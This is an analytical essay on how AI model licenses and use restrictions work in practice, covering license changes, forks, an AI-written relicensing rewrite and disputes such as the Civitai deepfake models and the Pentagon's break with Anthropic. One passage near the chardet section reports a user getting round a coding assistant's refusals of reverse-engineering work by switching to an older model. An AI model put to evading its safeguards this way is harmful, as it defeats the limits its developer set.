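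The audits also miss the people whom licenses are most likely to influence. Contractor and colleagues expected restrictions to work mainly through corporate lawyers, but the audits cover public repositories, and companies keep most of their product code private. If a company's lawyers read an OpenRAIL license and told its engineers to use an Apache model instead, the license would have changed what the company did, but an audit would show only a permissively licensed app built on a permissively licensed model.

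### The terms of the leading model families

Whether use restrictions are passed on to derived models matters less if developers stop imposing them. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues found 106 popular models with an acceptable use policy. Of these, 89 had custom licenses and 17 belonged to Google's Gemma family. Google has since dropped the restrictions from its newest Gemma models, and other large developers have also changed their terms.

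| Model family | License | List of forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Meta's own license | Yes |
| Gemma (Google) | Apache 2.0 since Gemma 4; Google's own terms before | Dropped in April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | MIT for R1 and later flagship models; DeepSeek's own license for V3 | Dropped in 2025 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Only in a separate policy that the licenses don't mention |
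| Kimi (Moonshot) | Moonshot's own license | No, but users must obey the law |

Meta has kept the most restrictions. TechTarget reported in 2026 that Meta's license still limits use in certain places and for certain purposes, in addition to its commercial conditions.

Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache license on April 2, 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the license as a way for developers to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then people had made over 100,000 variants of the earlier Gemma models. The new license doesn't by itself free those variants from the old terms, so a developer has to know which version of Gemma a model came from.

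Google still restricts people who use Gemma 4 on its servers. A user asked on Google's developer forum which rules applied to a tool he was building (Dawid_M, in *GEMMA API. Important question*). He was told that Google's Prohibited Use Policy covered him because he was using the model through Google's service rather than downloading the weights. Google thus attaches a list of forbidden uses to the model only where it could cut a user off.

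DeepSeek changed its terms more gradually. The license for its V3 model restricted how the model could be used, while its reasoning model R1 came out under MIT, as did V4-Pro. DeepSeek also published smaller models made by training other companies' models on R1's output. Chae and colleagues note that the original models' terms still apply to these, along with MIT. If the original was a Llama model, for example, Meta's list of forbidden uses still applies, and someone who reads only the MIT label will miss it.

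The conditions Moonshot has added concern money and credit. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT license that required companies to display the model's name in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The K3 license went further a year later, as Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot AI's license text exempts internal use and requires users to comply with the law, but it doesn't list forbidden purposes.

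According to a commentary in Interconnected, American companies have been signing these agreements. This gives Moonshot signed contracts with known businesses that run the model for many other people, which developers of OpenRAIL models usually lack. Moonshot could use the contracts to restrict the uses that hosts allow, although the license does not specify what the contracts must contain. The contracts would not bind someone who runs K3 privately.

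Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own license tag on Hugging Face (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Custom names like this make future audits harder. *Don't Trust the Label* found 765 different license names and excluded the chains containing the 495 it couldn't classify.

Google and DeepSeek have moved away from use restrictions, but the shift isn't uniform. *New Tools are Needed* reports that Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from a license with use restrictions to an open-source one and later back. But of the five families in the table, only Llama still lists forbidden uses in the license of its newest open models.

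### A standard license without use restrictions

Even a careful reader may struggle to tell which terms apply to a model. One model page on Nvidia's developer site names the company's open model license as the governing terms. It also lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma Terms of Use and Gemma's Prohibited Use Policy under "Additional Information". The notice doesn't explain how a license that permits any use fits with a policy that forbids some uses.

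The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, released OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) 1.1 on May 28, 2026, to replace such combinations with a single license. The foundation developed the license with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, and Nvidia has adopted it for its models. TechTarget reports that the license covers whatever a developer chooses to publish and grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law.

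OpenMDW avoids much of the uncertainty over who owns model weights, because a developer who wants others to use a model freely can grant every right that might exist. If nobody owns the weights, users lose nothing. The license requires little beyond attribution and has no list of forbidden uses.

Anyone who files or joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright does, however, lose their rights under OpenMDW. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that some open-source licenses have a similar clause but typically limit it to patents. He expects some programmers to object to including copyright, because they believe that AI companies trained models on their code without permission. Fontana saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over a standard license such as Apache 2.0.

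## What developers say about restrictions, and what they do when a license changes

Researchers have asked some developers and lawyers why developers keep or drop a restriction, which audits of license labels can't show. Companies that changed the license of a popular program provide more evidence, because users then had to accept the new terms or leave.

### The developers of a deepfake tool

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people from an open-source project whose software puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Some wrote the code, and others moderated the project's forums or used the software. In a public statement, the project rejects pornography made without consent, but it licenses the software under the GPL, which allows any use.

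The leaders had discussed adding a pornography filter, or a watermark to identify the videos as fakes, and decided against both. Many participants saw no point in a check that anyone could remove. One leader thought a filter would do harm, because somebody would fork the program and users would move to a version with no ethical guidelines or moderators. So besides being easy to remove, a check may cause the developer to lose contact with the users it hoped to influence.

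One participant thought a filter would stop many people, since those who want such videos care about the result and not how the software works. The participant expected that only "very good programmers" would remove it. The project never released a filter, so neither prediction has been tested.

The leaders do control whom they help. The program is hard to set up, and users ask for advice on a chat server and a forum. The leaders refuse to help anyone who wants to make pornography, and they ban people for asking. A fork of the program would not come with the people who answer questions. But one leader admitted that users who planned to make pornography wouldn't mention it. Another had seen evidence of pornographic use in crash reports and ignored it, because the reports helped him fix bugs.

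Participants often said they could do little about misuse, but the project's leaders responded when Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub made people log in to see it. They issued their public statements, deleted pornographic images from old GitHub discussions, and adopted a code of conduct so that GitHub would lift the login requirement. They complained that a rival project, which linked directly to a pornography site, had apparently not been treated the same way.

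Widder and colleagues chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and its leaders helped write the invitation to take part. Developers on the rival project might have given very different answers.

### People who choose restrictions

In 2024, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four experienced AI researchers and developers for half an hour each. The four had released language models, robotics software or computer vision software under licenses that restrict use. They wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. A roboticist wanted terms against destroying people or property, which ordinary software licenses lack. Developers could want such terms without believing they would stop a determined abuser. The interviewers asked what the restrictions would achieve, but the published analysis mostly covers why people chose them.

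The four also found licenses hard to write. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that his team couldn't have afforded the help it needed. Another had avoided editing an existing license because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. Several liked the idea of a questionnaire that generates a license based on which boxes are ticked.

The researchers built such a generator and opened it to the public in March 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 308 licenses people had made with it by May 2025, excluding obvious tests. More than half covered a model, and nearly half covered source code. The most popular type allowed only research use.

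Every license contained ten mandatory bans, and users could add up to 15 more. The most common bans were on deceiving people, breaking the law and spreading malware, and the least common were on activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people can more easily imagine a text generator writing fake news than killing someone. But users couldn't remove the mandatory bans, so we can't infer what users wanted from how often those ten appeared.

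Only about half of the users customized the clauses. The others apparently accepted the generator's defaults, even though the site's main purpose was customization. Whoever writes the default list may therefore have more influence over what AI licenses forbid than most of the developers who use them. Some of the 308 generated licenses may also never have been attached to a released model.

### What software lawyers see

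Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024), in *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer*, surveyed 30 American lawyers and compliance specialists who deal with open-source licenses, and interviewed 16 of them. The respondents came from mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts. The researchers also wrote to 724 people at the country's largest law firms, but none completed the survey.

Their answers somewhat support the idea that companies enforce licenses on themselves. Eighteen of the 30 said that improper use of licensed software had delayed development or a release at an organization they worked with. In eight cases, engineers had to rework the software. One in-house lawyer said that even a harmless-looking custom license needs extra vetting because it is unfamiliar. A company might therefore avoid a model with unusual use restrictions even if it has no interest in the forbidden uses.

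The same people described violations as very common. One compliance specialist said that no business complies unless there is a penalty, and that companies work out their odds of getting caught and find them low. Another respondent put the chance of anyone discovering copied code in a finished commercial product at "slim to none". Others disagreed about motives. An in-house lawyer said that some developer complained after every product launch and that the company then fixed the problem.

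Respondents said that lawsuits are rare and that public shaming often works better. Technology companies compete for engineers, who may not want to work for a company known for ignoring licenses. The same pressure could work against a well-known company that breaks a use restriction, but not against an anonymous harasser, who has no need to recruit.

### When the terms change

Wintersgill and colleagues also asked what happens when a program's owner changes its license. Users can accept the new terms, stay on the old version and give up security updates, or wait for someone to fork the program. Several well-known cases show how users responded.

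| Software | Trigger | Who left or forked, and how soon | Who paid for the work | Did the owner retreat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React | The Apache Software Foundation banned its patent clause, July 2017 | WordPress dropped its plans two months later; no major fork | Each team that switched | Yes, in September 2017 |
| Elasticsearch | Stricter license, January 2021 | Amazon announced a fork, OpenSearch, within about a week | Amazon | Partly, in August 2024 |
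| Terraform | Stricter license, August 2023 | Rival companies announced a fork, OpenTofu, about two weeks later | Companies selling services around Terraform | No retreat known |
| Redis | Stricter license, March 2024 | Existing contributors launched a fork, Valkey, eight days later | Their employers and other companies, including Amazon and Google | Partly, in May 2025 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | New model with stricter terms, June 2024 | The model-sharing site Civitai suspended it within days; no fork | No fork to pay for | Yes, in July 2024 |

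React, Facebook's library for building web pages, had a license under which anyone who sued Facebook over patents could lose the right to use Facebook's patents. ZDNet's *Facebook relicenses React in the face of open-source dev backlash* reports that the Apache Software Foundation put the license in "Category X", which barred React from Apache's products. Facebook at first refused to change the license because it expected to spend more time and money on meritless lawsuits if it did. Matt Mullenweg, a founder of the blogging software WordPress, had written a long announcement that WordPress was adopting React but decided not to publish it, according to a post quoted in the blog entry *Relicensing React, Jest, Flow, and Immutable.js* (2017).

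Facebook gave in about a week later. In *Relicensing React, Jest, Flow, and Immutable.js*, the company announced that it was moving React to the MIT license and apologized to the many teams that had gone through choosing an alternative. Facebook gave no number, so it isn't clear how many of those who complained actually left. It kept the patent clause on many of its other popular projects for the time being.

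The next three cases had a different cause. Elasticsearch (a search engine), Terraform (a tool for setting up cloud servers) and Redis (a fast database) each belonged to a company that relied mainly on that software for income. Larger cloud companies were selling the same software as a service, and the new licenses made this harder. The change may not have helped the companies financially. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) cites an analysis by the firm RedMonk that found no evidence of better financial results at companies that had relicensed. Elastic and Redis both later added the open-source AGPL as an option, but by then the forks had developers of their own.

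Civitai objected that the license for Stable Diffusion 3 was unclear and might give Stability AI too much control over models that others trained from it. Civitai didn't need a fork, because its users could keep using older versions of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI published a more generous license within weeks, whereas Elastic had taken more than three years. Elastic's customers had built their systems around its product, but hobbyists could do without a newly released model.

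### Which terms a fork can escape

A new license normally applies only to new releases. People who have the last version released under the old license can keep using and developing it on those terms. Amazon, for example, built OpenSearch from the last Apache 2.0 version of Elasticsearch.

A fork also keeps the license terms of the version it copied. Terraform had been under the Mozilla Public License, a mild form of copyleft, so OpenTofu's developers must keep the files they copied under that license. Forking React wouldn't have helped WordPress, because the copy would have had the same patent clause. The leaders of the deepfake project thought they too were bound by their program's existing license. One contributor said they would have to rewrite the whole program to make it closed source.

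Forking therefore protects users from restrictions that an owner adds later, but not from the original ones. Suppose A, the group that released an image generator in the earlier example, discovers a harmful use that its OpenRAIL license doesn't mention. A can forbid that use in the next version, but B can keep using the old weights under the old license. B is still bound by the restrictions in that license, even if it forks the model.

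Owners can relicense a program only if they have the rights to all of its code. Companies often get these rights by having outside contributors sign an agreement. Foster expects forks to be safer for users in this respect because they seldom have a single owner who can change the terms again.

### What kept the forks alive

Foster counted who had written the changes to each program and its fork. People from other companies had done much of the work on Redis before its license changed, and they took their knowledge to its fork, Valkey. Hardly anyone outside Elastic had contributed to Elasticsearch, or outside HashiCorp to Terraform, so their forks, OpenSearch and OpenTofu, had to start with new developers, but both survived. Experienced maintainers seem to have made a quick start easier, but a company willing to pay engineers could manage without them.

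All three forks had backing from companies whose business the new licenses threatened, and each could start from a usable last version under an open license. A ban on harassment would give no cloud company a similar reason to act, and few would want their name on a fork made to allow harassment. A well-funded public fork is therefore less likely, but small tools need far less money, and the deepfake project's rival managed without a big sponsor.

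These cases are also a selected sample. Foster found about 18 projects that companies had moved from an open-source license to a more restrictive one since 2018, and chose three because they had led to a lasting fork. She found only two other lasting forks, both from the same license changes by Elastic and HashiCorp. MongoDB, a database whose owner changed its license in 2018, isn't on the list. At most of the other projects, users presumably accepted the new terms, stayed on an old version or switched to something else, but nobody counted how many did each. Foster counted contributions to the code, so her figures can't show how many users followed a fork.

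### Forking a frontier model

Copying an open-weight model is easy, but continuing its developer's work is much harder. Programmers with the Redis source code can change any line and have everything its owner had except the staff. People with a model's weights usually can't correct a mistake in the original training data, because they don't have the data and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

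A few developers publish enough for others to fork the training process as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data and code of its OLMo models along with the weights, so anyone with enough chips could in principle retrain OLMo with changes. The dataset, Dolma, first had a license that restricted its use. The institute later replaced that license with an open one, which allowed the institute to release OLMo under Apache 2.0.

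If DeepSeek or Google stopped publishing new models under open licenses, users could keep the last open version, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch. That version would probably lose value faster than a database does, since newer models would soon overtake it. A coalition of companies could pay for a successor, but that would amount to founding a new AI laboratory. Switching to another developer's open model would be cheaper for most users. It is easier than changing databases because programs mostly send text to a model and read the answer.

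### Rewriting chardet with AI

A fork inherits the old terms because it contains the old code. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so someone who writes a new program for the same job can choose a new license. Companies used to prove that their new code was independent by using a "clean room", in which one team described what the original did and a second team that had never seen the original wrote new code from the description. Compaq recreated the basic software of IBM's personal computer this way in 1982. The clean-room method took several engineers weeks or months, and AI can now do something similar in hours, according to Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*.

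A dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects which character set a text uses, has become the best-known test. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a milder copyleft license than the GPL. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it since 2012, wanted a permissive license so that chardet could join Python's standard library, but he wrote in 2021 that he could not change the terms. In March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, which Anthropic's Claude had written from scratch under his direction, under the MIT license.

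Pilgrim objected that the rewrite was not done in a clean room, because Blanchard knew the old code well, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave him no extra rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to ensure new code isn't a copy. He had started in an empty folder and told Claude not to use any LGPL code. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29 percent similarity between the new version and the previous one, compared with 80 to 93 percent between other releases.

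That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, though most people would still consider it derived from the original. Willison found that Claude had looked at one file of the old code, a list of character sets, and thinks Claude was very likely also trained on chardet. The blog post *You never actually own a project* concludes that Blanchard gained no right to relicense the library, however he used Claude.

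On the other side, Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to stay under it. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material surviving from the old code. His opinion carries some weight because he didn't want copyleft to lose, and he said he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT license himself.

No court is known to have ruled on the question. Corbet expected the change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not succeed. Three weeks after the release, Blanchard switched to 0BSD, an even more permissive license that doesn't require credit, as chardet's *Changelog* (2026) records. In practice the LGPL terms no longer constrained him, whether or not a court would have enforced them.

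The dispute did affect other developers. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* (2026), Audrey Feldroy, who maintains a tool that relied on chardet, writes that she was eager to try the faster new version but first had to think through the licensing dispute. People's statements during the argument also differed from their earlier actions. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* counts 242 comments on Pilgrim's complaint, including offers to pay for lawsuits, and notes that Blanchard had maintained the library for years without money or help.

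Chardet is a small library, and Blanchard, who rewrote it, knew it better than almost anyone. But the rewrite may have drawn attention mostly because it kept the library's name. Corbet thought few people would have minded if Blanchard had released the same code as a new library under a different name. Developers may be replacing other copyleft code this way without anyone noticing.

The method also works on programs whose source code is secret. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) describes how the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude to make free imitations of seven Adobe programs, though he calls them very early versions. The article also quotes reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to refuse some reverse-engineering tasks. One user got around the refusals by switching to an older Claude model, and others could use an open-weight model, which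 its provider can't restrict.

Some developers have responded with stricter licenses. Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple computers, announced in November 2026 that it would move all its code from MIT to the GPL. Its developers said that others had copied unfinished work without credit or used AI to disguise where it came from, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). The GPL gives them a claim against someone who copies their new code into a closed product, but it will help less if courts decide that an AI rewrite is a new work. Everything they published earlier also remains available under MIT.

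Nearly half of the generated licenses contained use restrictions on source code, which developers could avoid in the same way, by replacing the code. Model weights are harder to replace because nobody can write them from a description. The closest equivalent is to train a new model on the old one's answers, but BigScience's license counts the result as a derived model, so the restrictions would still apply.

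## Disputes over forbidden uses of AI models

Journalists and researchers have documented a few cases in which people used a model in ways its terms forbid, or were accused of doing so. These people include military researchers and anonymous makers of celebrity deepfakes, and the terms include a ban on use in warfare and a requirement to give credit.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibits military use. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military tasks that they had built on Llama. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army, according to a Reuters report on the paper that Dawn carried as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that the researchers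 fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military conversations.

The evidence of a breach is unusually good because the researchers published it themselves. But they didn't specify what the army would use ChatBIT for, so their paper doesn't show that the forbidden project caused any harm.

Meta said that military use violated its terms, but it could do little more because the researchers already had the weights and needed nothing else from it. The case resembles Stallman's example of a state that practices torture and ignores a license. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, didn't see how China could be kept out, because its best AI scientists work so closely with American ones (Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The following July, RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, still described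 enforcing Llama's military ban as a challenge. By then, a Chinese military laboratory could use strong models without breaking anyone's terms, because DeepSeek was publishing them under the MIT license.

### Celebrity deepfakes on Civitai

Civitai, the model-sharing site that suspended Stable Diffusion 3, mostly hosts adapters, which are small add-ons that teach a large model such as Stable Diffusion to draw a particular style, object or person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on the site tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. In a smaller set the researchers labeled by hand, 96 percent of the models that imitated real people imitated women. Some of the people weren't famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making an adapter took as few as 20 pictures of the person and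 about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 33,804 such adapters at about the same time. They used the site's own flag for real people, whereas Hawkins and colleagues used uploaders' tags, so the close agreement between the counts makes the number of models fairly certain. The number of abusive pictures is unknown, because one adapter can produce any number of them and some people who downloaded one will have made harmless pictures or none.

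Many of these models may not have broken any rule. CompVis' license for Stable Diffusion forbids harassing or disparaging people but lacks BigScience's clause on impersonation, so an adapter that draws an actress may comply until someone uses it to humiliate her. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not models that imitate them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing example pictures that weren't suggestive. Hawkins and colleagues write in their summary that the models violate the terms of the sites hosting them. Their detailed analysis, however, concludes that the models on Civitai went against the intent of the rules but not the wording.

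Civitai could enforce a rule when it wanted to. It banned photorealistic models of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found none, though people who made such models would have had the most reason to hide them.

### Payment companies and the May 2025 ban

No developer of an image model is known to have used its license to get the celebrity models taken down, but payment companies got them removed within weeks.

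In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped people from earning money with content about real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). The site still lost its card processor, and from May 23 users could no longer pay by credit card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and picture of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week.

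The notice also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. It covers images, not the models that produce them. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), which another website adopted a year later, likewise provides for removing images within 48 hours. Civitai removed far more, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. The law may have made the payment companies more nervous, but the deadline and scope of the ban fit the companies' demands better than the act's requirements.

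The payment companies had power over the website but almost none over the people who made the models. According to Hawkins and colleagues, all the celebrity models together had earned about $1,500 in tips.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July 2025 users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If those figures are right, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared there, and people could no longer find them by searching for a celebrity's name. Wagner and Cetinic point out that Civitai could not delete copies on people's own computers.

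Sources disagree about whether Hugging Face's rules covered these models. Hawkins and colleagues think the company's ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents probably covers them. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids models of real people, and Hugging Face didn't answer its questions.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed a broader group of 23,947 image models across eight websites until May 2026. On April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, many of its models appeared on an archive site that has no published content policy. About 12 percent of the models they studied on that site had already been banned where they first appeared. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but "copying" may be more accurate, because the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in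 May. Their study is also of limited use for judging the ban on models of real people. They included any model made for a use that at least one of seven websites prohibits or restricts, so most of the models were for sexual pictures in general, and only 935 imitated real people.

Finished deepfake pornography also moved between websites. On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, closed because a "critical service provider" had dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they used posts about other kinds of pornography to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the vote and the closure. On all three, the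 actual number was at least as high as the estimate.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved without shrinking. Their data are better evidence that it moved than that it didn't shrink, because posts could increase on three forums while the total fell with the disappearance of MrDeepfakes' own posts. The law and the closure also came too close together to separate their effects. Websites had until May 2026 to set up the removal procedure the act requires, so the study tests the effect of the law's announcement more than of its enforcement.

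The closure shows how much a website depends on other businesses. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technology behind such images, lists cloud servers, domain names and login services among the services that deepfake sites and apps need. The companies that sell these services can shut a site down even if they own no rights in a model.

### A license change that Civitai obeyed

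Two months after the ban on real people, a developer's terms did affect Civitai. Stability AI changed its acceptable use policy to forbid sexually explicit content from July 31, 2025. On July 30, Civitai stopped running the affected models in its online image generator, along with 563 adapters and other models derived from them. It also removed fewer than 6,000 explicit pictures made with them (Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025)).

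Civitai complied even though many of its users objected. But it gave up little, since people had hardly used the 563 models and could still download them. The new policy also didn't affect the two versions of Stable Diffusion that people used most for this purpose, 1.5 and XL, because both had come out under earlier terms that still applied. Of the models of known origin in Wang and colleagues' study, more than half belong to two families derived from XL.

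A license claim worked against a company that ran the models on its own servers, but only for the newest models. Anyone who had downloaded the models could keep using them.

### Credit for Kimi and DeepSeek

Some developers ask for credit but don't restrict how people use their models. Breaches of these terms are easier to prove because they are visible in the product.

On March 19, 2026, the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. Users soon noticed references to Kimi, a model made by Moonshot. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, but said that about three quarters of the computing power had gone into its own further training. A Cursor cofounder called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*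 (2026).

Under the license of Kimi K2, the model's predecessor, a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from a product had to display Kimi's name in it. Cursor's developer was worth $29.3 billion, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, so it had very probably passed such a threshold. But Moonshot didn't accuse it of a breach. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". If that agreement had its own rules on credit, the public license may not have applied. Moonshot also had good reason to be friendly, since a well-known American product had just advertised its model.

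Two days before Composer 2 came out, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0. It described the model as Japan's largest self-developed model and mentioned support from the economy ministry (Black & White Path, in *Japan’s ‘Self‑Developed’ 700B AI Model*). Within a day, developers opened the model's configuration file and found the name "deepseek_v3", along with dimensions that matched DeepSeek's model exactly. The technology site KOCPC reports that Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's MIT license and added a notice file. On its model page, Rakuten licenses the model under Apache 2.0 and credits "the best from the open-source community".

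Rakuten complies with the MIT license if its notice file contains DeepSeek's copyright notice and the MIT text, because the license doesn't specify what the file must be called. Stricter terms may have applied, depending on which version of V3 Rakuten used. DeepSeek's original license for V3 restricted use, and the company switched to MIT with an improved version in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025)). The configuration file gives the model's type and dimensions, which don't show which version Rakuten used.

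DeepSeek is not known to have taken any action. It could have demanded that Rakuten include the notice, but Rakuten's public embarrassment had already made the model's origin widely known.

### A customer that rejected the terms

The biggest dispute over a hosted model, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, began without a breach of contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

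In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to summarize what followed. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the change, and it refused. On March 3, he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk. On March 6, the department ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

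Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that forbade military contractors to do any business with it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

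On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision is known as of December 5, 2026.

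The appeals court majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Any provider that can enforce its terms from its own servers can also stop a customer's work, and the court allowed the department to treat that as a danger. The department could avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the developer would then have no way to enforce its terms.

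Anthropic never gave permission for the two uses, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The department can buy AI from a company that accepts its clause, so Anthropic's terms may have changed who supplies the military more than how the military uses AI.

### Training on a rival's answers

Hosted providers forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A provider can search its own records for suspicious accounts and close them, but this doesn't undo any training that has already happened, and the evidence of that training is usually on the competitor's computers.

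A lawsuit might fail because, as Henderson and Lemley pointed out, copyright law may override terms of this kind. American officials have therefore discussed sanctions, which don't depend on the terms of service. As with Civitai, an outsider that can cut a company off from something it needs has more power over it than the party with the contract.

### Who gave way

Civitai and Cursor gave way, but the people who copied Civitai's models did not. This would be expected if terms work on visible companies that have something to lose but not on anonymous users. The other cases fit this explanation less well.

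| Who faced the terms or demand | What the other side could withhold | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military researchers | Nothing they still needed | No change known |
| People who copied Civitai's models | Accounts on one website | Uploaded the models elsewhere |
| Civitai, facing payment companies | Card payments | Deleted at least 50,000 models |
| Civitai, facing Stability AI | Permission to run its newest models | Stopped running them, kept the downloads |
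| Cursor | Its partnership, and users' trust | Named Kimi after users asked |
| Rakuten | Little, apart from its reputation | Added a notice file |
| US Department of Defense | Claude, which it could replace | Rejected the terms and excluded Anthropic |

Being identifiable makes a violator easier for a model's owner to find, but it doesn't make the violator comply. The Chinese researchers put their names on a paper, and it made no difference because Meta had nothing left to withhold. The Department of Defense was a known customer that had signed a contract, but it could hurt Anthropic more than Anthropic could hurt it.

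Reputation seemed to matter to Cursor, but admitting where a model came from is a small concession. The same embarrassment probably wouldn't make a company give up a profitable product. Concern about reputation also had an effect only after someone had found the evidence. It didn't prevent the omission at Cursor or Rakuten, two large companies whose customers include many programmers able to inspect a model.

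Whether a party depends on those who set the rules explains these cases better than whether its conduct is visible. Civitai tolerated models of real people for two and a half years while journalists reported on them, then removed them in the week its card payments stopped. Dependence also explains why license terms have so little effect on the use of downloaded weights, since people with a complete copy no longer depend on whoever wrote the license.

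Seven cases are too few to establish this explanation, which is easy to fit to them afterward. A company that depended heavily on a model's owner and broke the owner's terms anyway would be evidence against it, but such a company would also try hard not to be caught.

### Breaches that make the news

Each of these cases became public because someone left evidence in a research paper, a web page tag, or a configuration file. Rakuten could have renamed its model type before publishing its configuration file. A company that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't publish such a file. Hawkins and colleagues expect that many people train deepfake models at home and never upload them, so their count misses those models.

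Compliance leaves even less evidence. If 100 companies owed Moonshot credit and 95 gave it, the news would be about the other five. A company whose lawyers read Llama's policy and turned down a military customer would have no reason to announce it. Reports of disputes therefore can't show what share of users comply.

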